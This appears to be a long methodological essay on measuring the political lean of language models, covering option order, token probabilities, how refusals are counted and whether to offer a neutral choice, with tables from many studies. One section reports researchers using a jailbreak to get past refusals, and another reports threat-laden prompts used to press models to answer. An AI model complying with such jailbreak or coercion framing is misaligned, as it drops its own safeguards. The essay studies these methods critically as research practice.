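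Pooling can hide large order effects, even in a study with many items. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-analysed experiments in which models chose between texts by people and texts by models. In the typical run, order decided the choice for 40% of items. A model that always chose the first text would score exactly 50%, whatever it would have preferred on content.

Option labels can also bias the result. If the options are "A. Trump" and "B. Biden", a model may choose Trump because it favours the letter A rather than because he is listed first. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reviews research in which the letter had more influence than the position. Telling the model that the order is random doesn't remove the bias, and neither does asking it to reason step by step. The 2024 ballot asked for names, which avoids the effect of letters but not of position. A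 test that uses letters should vary them separately from the candidate order.

For a candidate ballot, the most useful report gives the votes for each order separately, along with the temperature and the number of runs. A researcher who has already balanced the order needs no extra runs to do this. Readers can then distinguish a 50–50 split in both orders from a 100–0 split in one and a 0–100 split in the other.

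### Token probabilities and written answers

When the software provides token probabilities, researchers can read them directly instead of counting votes. One request then gives an estimate of d that would otherwise take hundreds of runs, and it can distinguish odds of 30 to 1 from odds of a million to 1. But in 2025, Google's Gemini did not provide token probabilities, and ChatGPT provided them for at most the five most likely tokens at each position, according to *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025).

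The researcher must also read the probabilities at the right token, because a reply may not begin with a candidate's name. It may begin with "Sure", or with the "I" of "I can't vote". In the 2024 ballot, the name comes only after the opening bracket and the word "vote". A researcher can write that opening for the model and read the probabilities of the two names that might follow. But this measures what the model would write after it had begun to vote, so it misses cases where the model would normally refuse.

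Rescaling the probabilities has a similar effect. *Navigating the digital spectrum* rescales the probabilities of the four permitted answers to add up to 1. Suppose a model assigns 90% probability to the start of a refusal, 6% to A and 4% to B. After rescaling, it appears to favour A by 60 to 40. This preserves the ratio between A and B but hides the fact that the model would most likely have refused to answer.

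Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the two methods disagree. They gave six models 414 questions about public issues from American opinion surveys, and compared the most probable answer letter at the first token to the answer the model wrote. With the loosest instructions, the two differed in 66.2% of cases for Meta's Llama 2 7B and 13.3% for the larger Llama 2 70B. Refusals accounted for many of the mismatches, but not all. Stricter instructions to begin with a letter usually reduced the disagreement.

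A sample answer in the prompt could make the first-token method disagree more with the written answers. When the prompt included a made-up example ending in "Answer: C", the first-token method largely copied it, selecting C about 85% of the time for Llama 2 70B, while the written answers were more evenly spread. All six models date from 2023 or early 2024, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models, but the same error can occur with any model that opens with a preamble or a refusal.

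More recent tests also found that the method used to obtain a model's answer affects the answer. When *Navigating the digital spectrum* had Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models write a free response before choosing an option, their positions on the political map shifted systematically. The size of the shift is uncertain because the direct comparison used only 12 matching prompts per model. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) treats the method as a variable to test, alongside the model and the survey.

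Option order also affects token probabilities. Wang and colleagues shuffled each question's options ten times and found that written answers were more consistent than first-token answers in five of the six models. Some of that consistency may have come from models that refused in every order. A researcher who reads probabilities instead of counting votes still needs to test both orders, and should check a sample of full replies to see whether the model would have voted.

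## What refusals reveal and what they conceal

When a model refuses to choose a candidate, the researcher has to decide how to count the refusal. Leaving refusals out can make a handful of votes look like a firm preference, or even reverse the apparent lean. Refusals can also be evidence of bias, because a model may refuse more often when asked to criticise one politician than another.

### Ten European ballots

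Ricciuti counted refusals separately when he adapted the 2024 American ballot to Europe. For each of ten countries, he picked one left-wing and one right-wing politician and asked four models to vote in that country's next election. Each model received each ballot 100 times at a temperature of 1. He extracted the votes with a script and then inspected the output by hand.

The table gives votes for the left-wing candidate, votes for the right-wing candidate and refusals, in that order. Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash never refused, so their columns have only two numbers.

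| Election | Left and right candidates | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral Large | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Olaf Scholz, Friedrich Merz | 86–0–14 | 96–3–1 | 94–6 | 98–2 |
| France | Jean-Luc Mélenchon, Marine Le Pen | 21–0–79 | 6–0–94 | 93–7 | 100–0 |
| Italy | Elly Schlein, Giorgia Meloni | 71–0–29 | 21–70–9 | 49–51 | 72–28 |
| Spain | Pedro Sánchez, Santiago Abascal | 49–0–51 | 99–0–1 | 99–1 | 99–1 |
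| Poland | Włodzimierz Czarzasty, Jarosław Kaczyński | 7–0–93 | 57–2–41 | 47–53 | 74–26 |
| Romania | Marcel Ciolacu, Florin Cîțu | 62–0–38 | 100–0–0 | 62–38 | 100–0 |
| Netherlands | Jesse Klaver, Geert Wilders | 61–0–39 | 95–0–5 | 68–32 | 51–49 |
| Belgium | Paul Magnette, Bart De Wever | 77–4–19 | 91–9–0 | 51–49 | 79–21 |
| Czech Republic | Jan Hamáček, Tomio Okamura | 24–7–69 | 79–2–19 | 62–38 | 50–50 |
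| Sweden | Magdalena Andersson, Jimmie Åkesson | 41–0–59 | 90–0–10 | 82–18 | 99–1 |

Of the 4,000 answers, 2,762 named the left-wing candidate, 568 named the right-wing one and 670 were refusals. The only clear win for the right was Claude's 70 votes for Meloni. Ricciuti concludes that the models' left-wing lean extends well beyond American politics.

The refusals varied widely by country. Claude refused 94 of the French ballots but only one of the German ones and none of the Romanian or Belgian ones. The presence of a far-right candidate doesn't seem to explain the difference, since Claude refused only one Spanish ballot with Abascal, the leader of Vox, and five Dutch ballots with Wilders. GPT-4o refused Polish ballots most often, and Claude also refused those fairly often. Ricciuti infers that the models' safety mechanisms depend on context, which fits the numbers but doesn't explain why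 Claude refused so many French ballots.

Ricciuti also names a "winner" for each ballot. A candidate, or refusal, wins if it is significantly more common than both other results. Otherwise, he records a tie. GPT-4o refused 93 of 100 times on the Polish ballot, so refusal should win under that rule, but he lists the left as the winner in his table, with only seven votes. This looks like a mistake, since he correctly labels the French result (21 votes to 0, with 79 refusals) as "Refused".

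The label "Tie" is also ambiguous, because a candidate can tie with either another candidate or refusal. Mistral's Italian ballot was a tie between Schlein and Meloni. In GPT-4o's Spanish ballot, Sánchez tied with refusal and Abascal received no votes.

### Dropping the refusals

GPT-4o chose Mélenchon in 21 of its 100 runs of the French ballot and refused to choose in the other 79. If a researcher drops the refusals, the left's share becomes 100%. Judging by the count alone, if the model had voted every time, the left's share could have been anywhere from 21% (all 79 remaining votes for Le Pen) to 100% (all 79 for Mélenchon).

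Pollsters face the same problem with people who don't respond. In *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, Dominitz and Manski (2024) set out the calculation for a race between two candidates. If L is the share of all answers that name the left-wing candidate and N is the share of refusals, the left's possible share runs from L to L + N. This range is always N wide, so more runs don't narrow it if the refusal rate stays the same. When nothing is known about the missing answers, they recommend reporting the midpoint, because it minimises the largest possible error. For the French ballot, that gives 60.5% for the left, give or take 39.5 points.

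The comparison with polls is limited because a model that refuses may have no hidden vote, while a voter who hangs up on a pollster may still have a preference and later cast a ballot. The range therefore describes what the model might have written if it had been made to answer, which could depend on how it was made to do so.

Most of Ricciuti's results would hold even if every refusal were counted as a vote for the trailing candidate. In 30 of the 40 ballots, the left-wing candidate received more than half of all 100 answers, counting refusals, so the refusals could not have given the right a majority. A few of those majorities are as thin as 51 to 49, but most are large. The refusals could have changed which candidate came out ahead in only six ballots: GPT-4o's in France, Spain, Poland, the Czech Republic and Sweden, and Claude's in France.

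The ranking of the models is much less certain, because GPT-4o refused nearly half of its ballots. Among the votes cast, the left received 98% from GPT-4o, 90% from Claude, 82% from Gemini and 71% from Mistral. Counting refusals, the left's share of GPT-4o's ballots was 50%. If GPT-4o had answered every ballot, that share could have been anywhere from 50% to 99%, so it might lean left the most or the least of the four.

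A high refusal rate also leaves few votes to analyse. Even if a model named Kaczyński in a third of the votes it cast, a result of seven votes to none against him in Poland would not be surprising.

Refusals can even make a model appear to lean the wrong way. Suppose a model that never refused would choose the left-wing candidate in 60 of 100 runs and the right-wing candidate in 40. With refusals allowed, it declines to answer in half of the runs where it would have chosen the left and a tenth of those where it would have chosen the right. The researcher then counts 30 votes for the left, 36 for the right and 34 refusals, so the model appears to lean right.

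In general, if p is the model's inclination to the left and r_L and r_R are its refusal rates for left and right answers, then

observed odds for the left = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − r_L) / (1 − r_R)]

In the example, the true odds are 1.5, and refusals multiply them by 0.5/0.9, which gives observed odds of 0.83. When the two refusal rates are equal, this factor is 1, and refusals reduce the number of votes without changing each candidate's share.

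GPT-4o's Spanish result, 49–0–51 (Sánchez–Abascal–refusal), has two very different possible explanations. The model might always favor Sánchez but refuse about half the time, or it might be evenly split but refuse whenever it would otherwise have named Abascal.

The plausibility of the second reading depends on when the model refuses. When a model replies directly with one line of JSON, the first token usually determines whether it will vote, before any name appears. The software draws that token at random, so among runs of the same prompt, the ones that end in refusal are a random selection. If they had begun with the opening bracket instead, the names would have followed in the same proportions as in the other runs. GPT-4o was probably answering this way, which makes the first reading of the Spanish result more likely.

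Refusals can distort the count more easily when they happen after the model has started choosing a candidate. A model that reasons before it answers may start to favour a candidate and then decline, or a separate filter may block a reply that already contains a name. Pooling different prompts creates a similar risk. If a model refused more often when Le Pen came first, most of its votes would come from ballots that listed Mélenchon first, and swapping the names would no longer cancel the order effect. To check for this, researchers need to report both votes and refusals for each order.

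Researchers can sometimes learn about missing answers by asking again. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues measured how far models moved towards the politics of users who described themselves as liberal or conservative. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the gap between the two groups was 0.615 points on a five-point scale. But so many answers were missing that the worst-case range was −0.045 to 1.146, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

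But Haiku answered some of the questions on a second attempt, and those answers alone gave a gap of 0.472. Treating every missing answer as neutral gave 0.551. A true gap of zero now looks unlikely, because the answers still missing would have to be very different from the recovered ones. They could be, since the questions a model refuses repeatedly may be of a different kind. GPT-6 Luna answered nearly everything, so its gap ranged only from 0.676 to 0.682.

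### Refusals that differ by politician

A model that refuses to choose between two candidates on a ballot withholds its vote from both. When a question concerns only one politician, a refusal can help that politician if the user asked for their failures, or harm them if the user asked for their achievements.

Potter and colleagues put such questions to the same 18 models that had voted in their Biden–Trump ballot. For each of 45 political topics, they asked separately about each candidate's policies, the positive effects of those policies and the negative effects. They asked each model every question ten times, which produced 48,600 answers in total. The average refusal rates were as follows.

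| Question | Biden's policies | Trump's policies |
|---|---|---|
| What the policies are | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Their positive effects | 15.8% | 21.0% |
| Their negative effects | 35.6% | 16.9% |

The models were about twice as likely to refuse to criticise Biden's policies as Trump's, and somewhat more likely to refuse to praise Trump's policies than Biden's. Every model showed this pattern, and it was especially strong in the Claude models and Qwen.

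Biden was still in office, so older training data contained less about the effects of his policies. That could explain more refusals about Biden in general, but not why the models described the benefits of his policies more readily than those of Trump's. The figures are therefore better evidence of unequal treatment than a refusal to vote would be, although they don't show whether the cause is a preference for Biden or safety training that treats some criticism as more sensitive.

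Potter and colleagues used an automated detector to identify refusals, and they noticed that it tended to label answers about Trump as refusals more often than answers about Biden. They replaced the names with "A" and "B" before running it, because otherwise the detector could have caused some of the difference between the candidates.

More recent models refuse far less often in some political tests. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) evaluated political even-handedness and recorded refusal rates of 1% for GPT-5.5, 3% for Claude Opus 4.7, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10% for Grok 4.3. These rates aren't comparable to those of 2024 because the requests were different. Even when a model rarely refuses, its refusals can still fall mostly on one political side.

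*Poli-Bias* (2026) shows that models with similar overall refusal rates can differ in how evenly they refuse. It uses paired prompts about international conflicts and counts the pairs in which a model refuses only one version. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B fully refused a similar share of prompts, 21.1% and 22.2%, but GPT-OSS refused only one version in 3.8% of pairs, compared with 18.0% for Qwen.

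Unequal refusals reached a large audience in September 2024, when a video showed a woman asking Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, why she should vote for Trump. Alexa replied that it could not promote a party or candidate. When asked the same question about Harris, it called her "a strong candidate with a proven track record of accomplishments" and gave more reasons, as The Washington Post reported in *Amazon’s Alexa favored Harris over Trump after AI upgrade* (2024). Trump's spokesman accused Amazon of election interference, while Amazon called the answers errors.

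Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa's pro-Harris responses weren't pre-programmed*, citing a source familiar with Amazon's briefing to congressional staff, reports that the company had written manual blocks for questions about Trump and Biden. It had not added one for Harris, who entered the race in July, because few users were asking about her. Between July 21 and September 2, users asked Alexa for reasons to vote for Trump 14,000 times and for reasons to vote for Harris 225 times. The Post, citing internal documents, adds that the answer about Harris came from a language model that Amazon had installed the year before to make Alexa more accurate.

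Alexa's refusal on Trump came from a hand-written rule, so it doesn't show how the language model would have answered. If Amazon had removed the block, the model might have praised Trump just as warmly. Users still received unequal answers. The blocks were also narrow. An Amazon employee found that Alexa would give reasons *not* to vote for Trump, and staff then blocked that answer too.

Models can also refuse questions about Harris rather than Trump. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) analysed daily requests to predict how voters would rate the two candidates in exit polls. Claude 3 Haiku gave percentages for Trump but declined to give them for Harris, so it was included only in the analysis of Trump. The remaining models may be the ones most willing to make confident predictions. A comparison of two politicians should use the same models for both, or at least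 report whether doing so changes the results.

### Language, context and regulation

The same model may answer a political question in one language and refuse it in another. Urman and Makhortykh (2025), in *The silence of the LLMs*, compared chatbots' answers in Russian, Ukrainian and English. Bard, the Google chatbot since renamed Gemini, consistently refused to answer Russian-language questions about Vladimir Putin, even when Google's search engine could find the information. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, cites that study's refusal rates as 90% in Russian and 19% in English.

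The refusals withheld praise of Putin as well as criticism, so they don't show support for him. But their effect was hardly neutral for Russian speakers, who already had less access to independent reporting. Urman and Makhortykh found that Bard's refusals generally matched censorship guidelines that Russian authorities had reportedly given to the search company Yandex, though this doesn't show that Google followed the guidelines. The researchers also found that Gemini later restricted more political information than Google had officially confirmed.

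Government regulation may influence Chinese models more directly. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. Models from outside China refused less than 3% of the time.

Training data could explain some of the gap, because censorship has removed many political events from the Chinese internet. But it is probably not the main cause, because the language of the question mattered less than the country where the developer was based. If training data were the main cause, asking in English should have removed most of the difference. The gap was also much smaller on less sensitive topics, so it doesn't seem to come from a general tendency to refuse. ChatGLM, the Chinese model most willing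 to answer, predated the national rules on generative AI that took effect in August 2023. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison does not prove that regulation caused the refusals. Regulation is still a likely reason, and a model that refuses because of it may lean almost any way in the answers it does give.

A longer prompt can change the refusal rate as much as a change of language. Barmettler asked nine leading models to vote yes or no on 48 Swiss referendums held between 2021 and 2026, using the government's booklets in the four national languages. When Gemini 3.1 Pro received only a short German summary, it refused 98% of the votes. When it received the full German text, including the arguments for and against, it refused 13%. With the short summary in Romansh, which about 60,000 people speak regularly, it refused 54%.

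More context doesn't always reduce refusals. Grok 4.20 rarely refused to vote when given the short versions, but with the longer texts it refused 22–27% of votes in German and 50–73% in French. A test that used only short German prompts would have suggested that Gemini avoids politics and Grok does not, but with the full German text Gemini refused less often than Grok.

Barmettler left Gemini out of his main comparison because its 98% refusal rate left almost nothing to compare. That was reasonable, but it means his findings about how models vote describe only the models that voted when given a short summary.

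His results for Mistral Large show how bounds can support a finding despite missing data. Mistral voted yes on 17% of the referendums in German and on 82% in Romansh. But it refused 42% of the Romansh votes, so the 82% is based on about 28 answers. If it had voted no every time it refused, its yes rate in Romansh would have been about 48%, still well above the 17% in German. The language of the prompt therefore changed Mistral's votes even under the least favourable assumption.

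### Recognising a refusal

All of these rates depend on how the researcher identifies a refusal. Barmettler's program looked for a yes or a no, and it counted ambiguous replies and replies of several paragraphs as refusals. Some of the replies behind Gemini's 98% refusal rate may therefore have discussed the referendum without answering yes or no. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues had the same problem with a smaller Gemini model, which often gave an overview of an issue instead of the rating they had asked for. A reader might find such an overview more useful than a flat "I can't help with that", but both appear in the data as a missing answer.

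Small details of the text search used to count refusals can change the result. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, tested how three small open models responded to prompts about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. In one set, which asked what help to give people, Llama 3.1 8B refused 58 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans, a ratio of 1.76. The researchers' original search matched "can't" only with a straight apostrophe, so it missed 20 refusals that Llama had written with a curly one, all of them about North Koreans, and gave a ratio of 1.15.

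Kashif and colleagues also show why it doesn't help to score the wording of refusals as if they were ordinary answers. In their other set of prompts, Llama refused questions about North Koreans more than twice as often as those about Americans. Using a standard list of biased words, the researchers found 2.16 times as much biased language in completed answers about North Koreans as in those about Americans. When they included the refusals, the ratio fell to 1.95 because "I can't assist with that request" contains no biased words, so the group that Llama refused more often appeared to receive fairer treatment.

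Another word list showed a larger disparity once refusals were included, but only because the software split "can't" in two and the list happened to contain "can". Language models acting as judges did no better, since each judge was given one reply at a time and couldn't compare how often the model refused each group.

Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the results for completed answers. They tested nationality rather than party, and only one of their three models refused anything, but the same reasoning applies to politicians. If a model refuses to criticise one candidate and politely criticises the other, the bias is in the difference between the refusal rates, and an analysis of only the completed answers will miss it.

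### Answers obtained by suppressing refusals

Some researchers try to fill the gaps left by refusals by rewording the prompt until the model answers. Potter and colleagues did so with a fictional election. Yang and colleagues used their jailbreak whenever a plain question got no usable answer, but the answers it produces may not match those a model gives without a jailbreak.

Yang and colleagues put 32 questions on eight topics to 43 models, and the jailbreak's effect on response rates varied by model.

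| Model | Plain question | Jailbreak | Both steps combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.1% | 97.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.1% | 94.4% | 97.6% |
| Qwen2 72B | 90.4% | 92.9% | 97.3% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 77.6% | 80.2% | 89.6% |
| ERNIE 4.0 | 67.1% | 67.8% | 84.4% |
| Falcon 7B | 82.2% | 88.7% | 88.9% |

The jailbreak nearly doubled Llama's response rate. ERNIE's response rate was about two-thirds with each prompt, but the combined rate was much higher, so the two prompts must often have failed on different attempts.

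To check whether the jailbreak had changed the answers, Yang and colleagues averaged each model's scores on each topic, giving a list of 344 numbers for each method. They compared the lists using cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists are proportional. The combined answers had a similarity of 0.98 to the plain answers and 0.91 to the jailbreak answers. Yang and colleagues take this as confirmation that their method raises the response rate without changing the pattern of opinions.

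The figure of 0.98 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes largely from comparing the plain answers with themselves. The combined method keeps the plain answer wherever one exists, so plain answers make up about nine-tenths of GPT-4o-mini's combined answers and about half of Llama's.

A direct comparison of plain and jailbreak answers would be more informative. Yang and colleagues don't report one, but their two cosine similarities, 0.98 and 0.91, limit what it could be if all the comparisons used the same entries. Those similarities correspond to angles of about 11.5 and 24.5 degrees between the lists compared. The angle between the plain and jailbreak answers must lie between the difference and the sum of those angles, or roughly 13 to 36 degrees, which puts their direct similarity between 0.81 and 0.97.

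It is also hard to judge whether 0.81 would be a good match. Yang and colleagues use a scale from 1 to 5 for half their topics, and two lists of random scores on that scale have a similarity of about 0.8 unless the researcher first centres the scores on zero. Because the measure covers all eight topics at once, close agreement on climate change could hide a large change on the presidential race.

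A deeper problem is that any such check can compare the two kinds of answer only where the model gave both, and the answers of most interest are those it gave only when jailbroken. Besides getting the model to answer, a jailbreak may bring out a different character from the assistant that refused. That could conceivably explain why Gemini 1.5 Pro always voted Republican in Yang and colleagues' study but always for Harris in the other, though the two tests differed in several ways.

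The most convincing test would use ballots that a model refuses only some of the time. GPT-4o voted willingly in 21 of its 100 French ballots and chose Mélenchon each time. If a reworded prompt removed the refusals and the model still chose him almost every time, whichever name came first, that would be good evidence that the new wording had recovered the same tendency. If Le Pen received a large share of the votes, the wording would have changed the model's choice as well as its willingness to choose. Claude cast only six willing votes in its French ballots, so the test would need many more runs, and it would be impossible for a model that always refuses.

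## What changes when the model may choose neither

Ricciuti's French ballot gave GPT-4o two names and no way to decline, so each of the model's 79 refusals broke the instructions. If the ballot had listed "neither", the model could have declined to pick a candidate and still followed the instructions with a valid JSON reply. An abstention option therefore removes much of the conflict between training a model to obey and training it to stay neutral. The researcher also no longer has to guess which replies count as refusals.

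The wording of the option matters because there are several ways of not choosing. "Neutral" or "equal preference" means that neither candidate is better. "It depends" implies that the question leaves out something important, such as what the voter cares about. "Prefer not to answer" implies nothing about the candidates, so a model with a strong preference could choose it without contradiction.

In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) cite research with human respondents suggesting that middle categories such as "maybe" are ambiguous rather than neutral. They conclude that offering one is not the same as letting a model decline. In their own experiment, they collected free-text replies to 105 statements about American politics and had another model sort each reply into one of four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer". The last category received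 92.55% of ChatGPT 3.5's replies and 55.02% of those from a small Llama 3.2 model. Since the scale had no neutral category, the experiment only partly separated neutrality from refusal, and balanced essays were probably counted together with flat refusals.

Wachter and colleagues infer that ordinary chatbots are much less ideologically biased than earlier studies claimed. A high rate of avoidance can't establish that, because it doesn't show how a model would have answered. They also scored the remaining answers, and both ordinary models fell between versions that the researchers had trained to be liberal and conservative. That range is wide, so a model could fall inside it and still lean noticeably to one side.

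### The dispute over forcing

In early 2024, Röttger and colleagues gave ten models the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test with the usual four answer options, but left out the instruction to pick one. The open model Zephyr and three of the four GPT models never gave a valid answer. An early version of Mistral 7B gave valid answers most often, 75.8% of the time.

The researchers then read 100 of the invalid answers. In 95 of them the model said it had no opinions, but only six were refusals. The model argued for both sides in 63 and for one side in 22, so a disclaimer did not guarantee balance. A single "neither" option would have grouped nearly all of these replies together.

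Röttger and colleagues also found that compliance depended on how the prompt pressed the model to choose. In some prompts, they added that the user would lose their job, or that the user's grandmother would die, unless the model picked an option. GPT-4 rarely complied. The Llama 2 models complied with a plain instruction to choose but not with prompts that included a threat. A researcher who reports only the prompt that worked is therefore also selecting which models appear in the results.

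In the published discussion of his own tests, Rozado accepts that the objection to forcing a choice is "more valid" than the objection that models answer inconsistently, and he recommends that future studies look at open-ended answers. But he rejects the comparison to a spinning arrow, because his results pointed in a similar direction across models, tests and repeated attempts. When a model retook a test with different wording around the questions, its score typically varied by about 8% of its average.

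When he reran the test without the closing instruction to choose, the results hardly changed, though the average share of invalid answers rose from 11% to 20%. But the prompts still listed the allowed answers, and his procedure retried an invalid answer up to ten times, so a model that declined nine times and then picked an option would count as having picked it. The rerun is therefore weaker evidence about the effect of forcing a choice than the similar results suggest. It shows which way models lean when they answer, but not how readily they take a side.

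The two positions are more compatible than the argument suggests. When Röttger and colleagues changed only the wording of the opening question, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 propositions and Mistral on 14. Both models still stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under all ten wordings, because contradictions on single propositions partly cancel out over a long test. A candidate ballot has only one question, so contradictions cannot cancel out, and this instability is a bigger problem there than in Rozado's tests.

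Those models are now old, but current ones still differ widely in how often they take a side when they aren't forced to. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six models on 107 issues from the Swedish election campaign, using neutrally framed prompts. OpenAI's model gave mostly neutral or ambivalent answers on 77 issues and Claude on 31. Grok mostly supported the proposition on 50 issues and DeepSeek on 38. The propositions came from both left and right, so these figures don't measure political lean. No model mostly refused on any issue. A forced choice would presumably change the behaviour of OpenAI's model far more than Grok's, so comparing their forced answers is less fair than it looks.

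### Rankings built from forced pairs

Researchers can use forced choices to rank more than two options. They show the model every possible pair, record which option it picks, and rank the options by their number of wins. This produces a ranking even if the model has hardly any preference, since an option can win every comparison by a tiny difference in probability.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used forced choices between two options in *Utility Engineering* to study what models value. In one experiment, a model had to choose between saving some number of lives in one country and some number in another. The researchers varied the numbers to estimate exchange rates between lives in different countries. They reported that GPT-4o valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. They described such results as signs of deeply ingrained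 biases.

Khan and colleagues suspected that the missing neutral option was responsible. They asked GPT-4o to compare every pair of the same 11 countries in both directions, three times each, at the original study's temperature of 1. This made 330 comparisons for each of two answer scales. One scale had four points, each favouring one of the two countries, and the other added a middle point labelled "No preference".

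On the four-point scale, GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others. On the five-point scale, it chose "No preference" every time, so all 11 countries scored 0.50. Khan and colleagues conclude that a model's answers result largely from how researchers ask, and that the original ranking may be due more to the test than to GPT-4o.

The experiment clearly shows that GPT-4o doesn't rank human lives when it can avoid doing so, but it is less conclusive about the ranking itself. "No preference" is the socially approved answer to a question about whose life matters more, and a developer would want a model to give that answer regardless of the associations it had learned. Khan and colleagues also averaged ratings instead of estimating exchange rates, and they tested only one model. Mazeika and colleagues could also point to their argument that the preferences of larger models are increasingly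 coherent. Purely arbitrary picks would often be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. If the picks form a consistent order, something in the model is producing it, even if the model chooses neither option when allowed.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, taken from the published principles of Anthropic and OpenAI. They first asked each model directly which of two values it prioritized, then gave it 3,000 dilemmas in which acting on one value meant sacrificing another. The model had to pick a side in the forced version, but could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" in the expanded version.

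When asked directly to rank pairs of values, the models declined between 48.2% and 100% of the time, answering "Equal Preference" or "Depends" instead. In the dilemmas, the Llama models still mostly picked a side, while small Mistral models almost never did. Google's Gemma 3 4B answered "Equal Preference" about 70% of the time, and Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B relied mainly on "Depends" in the direct questions. Mahajan and colleagues count both answers as neutral, though calling two values equally important is different from saying that the choice depends on context.

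They then checked whether each model's ranking from the direct questions matched its ranking from the dilemmas, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side in both, the correlation was about 0.2. When it could stay neutral in the direct questions but not in the dilemmas, the correlation rose to about 0.7, apparently because the neutral option removed close calls that had added mostly noise.

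This result is a reason not to force a choice in the direct questions, but it also shows that forced answers can contain real information. Arbitrary picks in the dilemmas could hardly have matched the preferences the model gave elsewhere without being forced. When the researchers allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas too, the correlations for many models fell to around zero or below, because too few decisive answers remained for a reliable ranking.

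*The Neutral Mask* (2026) applies the argument against forcing to politics, arguing that the left lean in earlier studies may come from forced-choice tests, which make balance impossible. The one instruction-tuned model it examined gave balanced answers to all 84 open-ended prompts. This is a good explanation for why a model takes a side at all, but it doesn't explain why so many models take the same side. Removing "neither" from a Biden–Trump ballot affects both candidates equally, so if the votes still go to Biden whichever candidate is listed first, something other than the missing option must favour him. That could be a political preference, a memory of the 2020 result or a simple association with his name.

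### Preferences that survive a neutral option

*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) defends forced choices as a way to expose bias. The researchers tested open models for bias about gender, race and religion, mostly with questions that have no correct answer. In a simplified example, a school needs a maths teacher. The researchers can ask in separate prompts whether the school should hire Mary and whether it should hire James, or ask which of the two it should hire.

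The direct comparison revealed much more bias than the separate questions, which usually revealed little. This may be partly because a model answering separate questions can say yes to both Mary and James, which hides any preference between them. When the text contained enough information to settle the question, the two methods revealed almost the same amount of bias.

Marcuzzi and colleagues then added a third option, "Prefer not to answer", always listed last. They excluded the answers that chose it and measured bias as the gap between the two groups' shares of the rest. A gap of 0 means an even split, and 100 means the model always picks the same group. They report that the third option rarely moved the gap by more than five points and that the remaining answers closely matched the forced ones.

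Their detailed results for gender support a weaker claim. Across ten models and five tests, the gap changed by five points or more in 23 of the 50 cases. It was most stable on StereoSet, where the model picks which of two sentences describes a more unusual situation. The models chose the third option in at most 19.6% of answers there, and usually in under 5%, so it could have little effect on the gap. On BBQ, a set of short ambiguous stories, they chose it in 80.5% to 99.7% of answers, and the gap fell by more than five points for nine of the ten models.

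Even those falls don't show that the preference went away, because the researchers ran each prompt 25 times and recorded an even split if no run produced a choice between the groups. DeepSeek's variant of Llama 70B abstained 99.5% of the time on BBQ, and its average gap fell from 24.2 to 8.2 points. At that rate, at most about one prompt in eight could have received a committed answer, and the rest counted as a gap of zero. For the average to reach 8.2, the gap on the prompts with committed answers must have been about 60 points or more, so the few choices the model still made were more one-sided than its forced ones.

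The gap also rose on another test, where the scoring did not contribute to the increase. Asked whether a man or a woman was more likely to have written a toxic sentence, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B abstained in 48% of its answers, and the gap rose from 84.8 to 99.8 points. Models overwhelmingly attributed such sentences to men, which could be a guess about who writes them rather than a preference for either sex. Still, the rise fits what Mahajan and colleagues found. If a model abstains mainly on close calls, the remaining answers will look more decisive than the full set.

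So a model can choose the neutral option almost every time, as it did for Khan and colleagues, and still have a preference, as Marcuzzi and colleagues argue. How often a model abstains is separate from how it divides its other answers. Suppose that a model scores candidate A 0.5 higher than candidate B, and that adding a neutral option doesn't change this difference. At a temperature of 1, the model would answer 1,000 ballots as follows.

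| Score of the neutral answer | Votes for A | Votes for B | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not offered | 622 | 378 | – |
| Same as B's | 452 | 274 | 274 |
| 3 above B's | 73 | 44 | 883 |
| 5 above B's | 11 | 7 | 982 |

A receives about 1.6 times as many votes as B in every row. But a researcher who ran only 100 ballots in the last row would expect 98 neutral answers and two votes, far too few to detect the preference. Similarly, GPT-4o's 330 neutral answers about human lives don't show whether the model has an underlying ranking of countries.

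The table assumes that adding an option leaves the other scores unchanged, which isn't always true of real models. The extra line changes the prompt, and a model that reasons before answering may reason differently if it can choose neither. The subject also matters. Many models have presumably learned a standard reply to questions about the worth of human lives, but not to questions about which sentence is more unusual, and this could explain why they abstained so much more in the study about lives. Neither study asked about candidates. Developers train assistants to stay neutral on elections, so a ballot may well be closer to the question about lives, though that is a guess.

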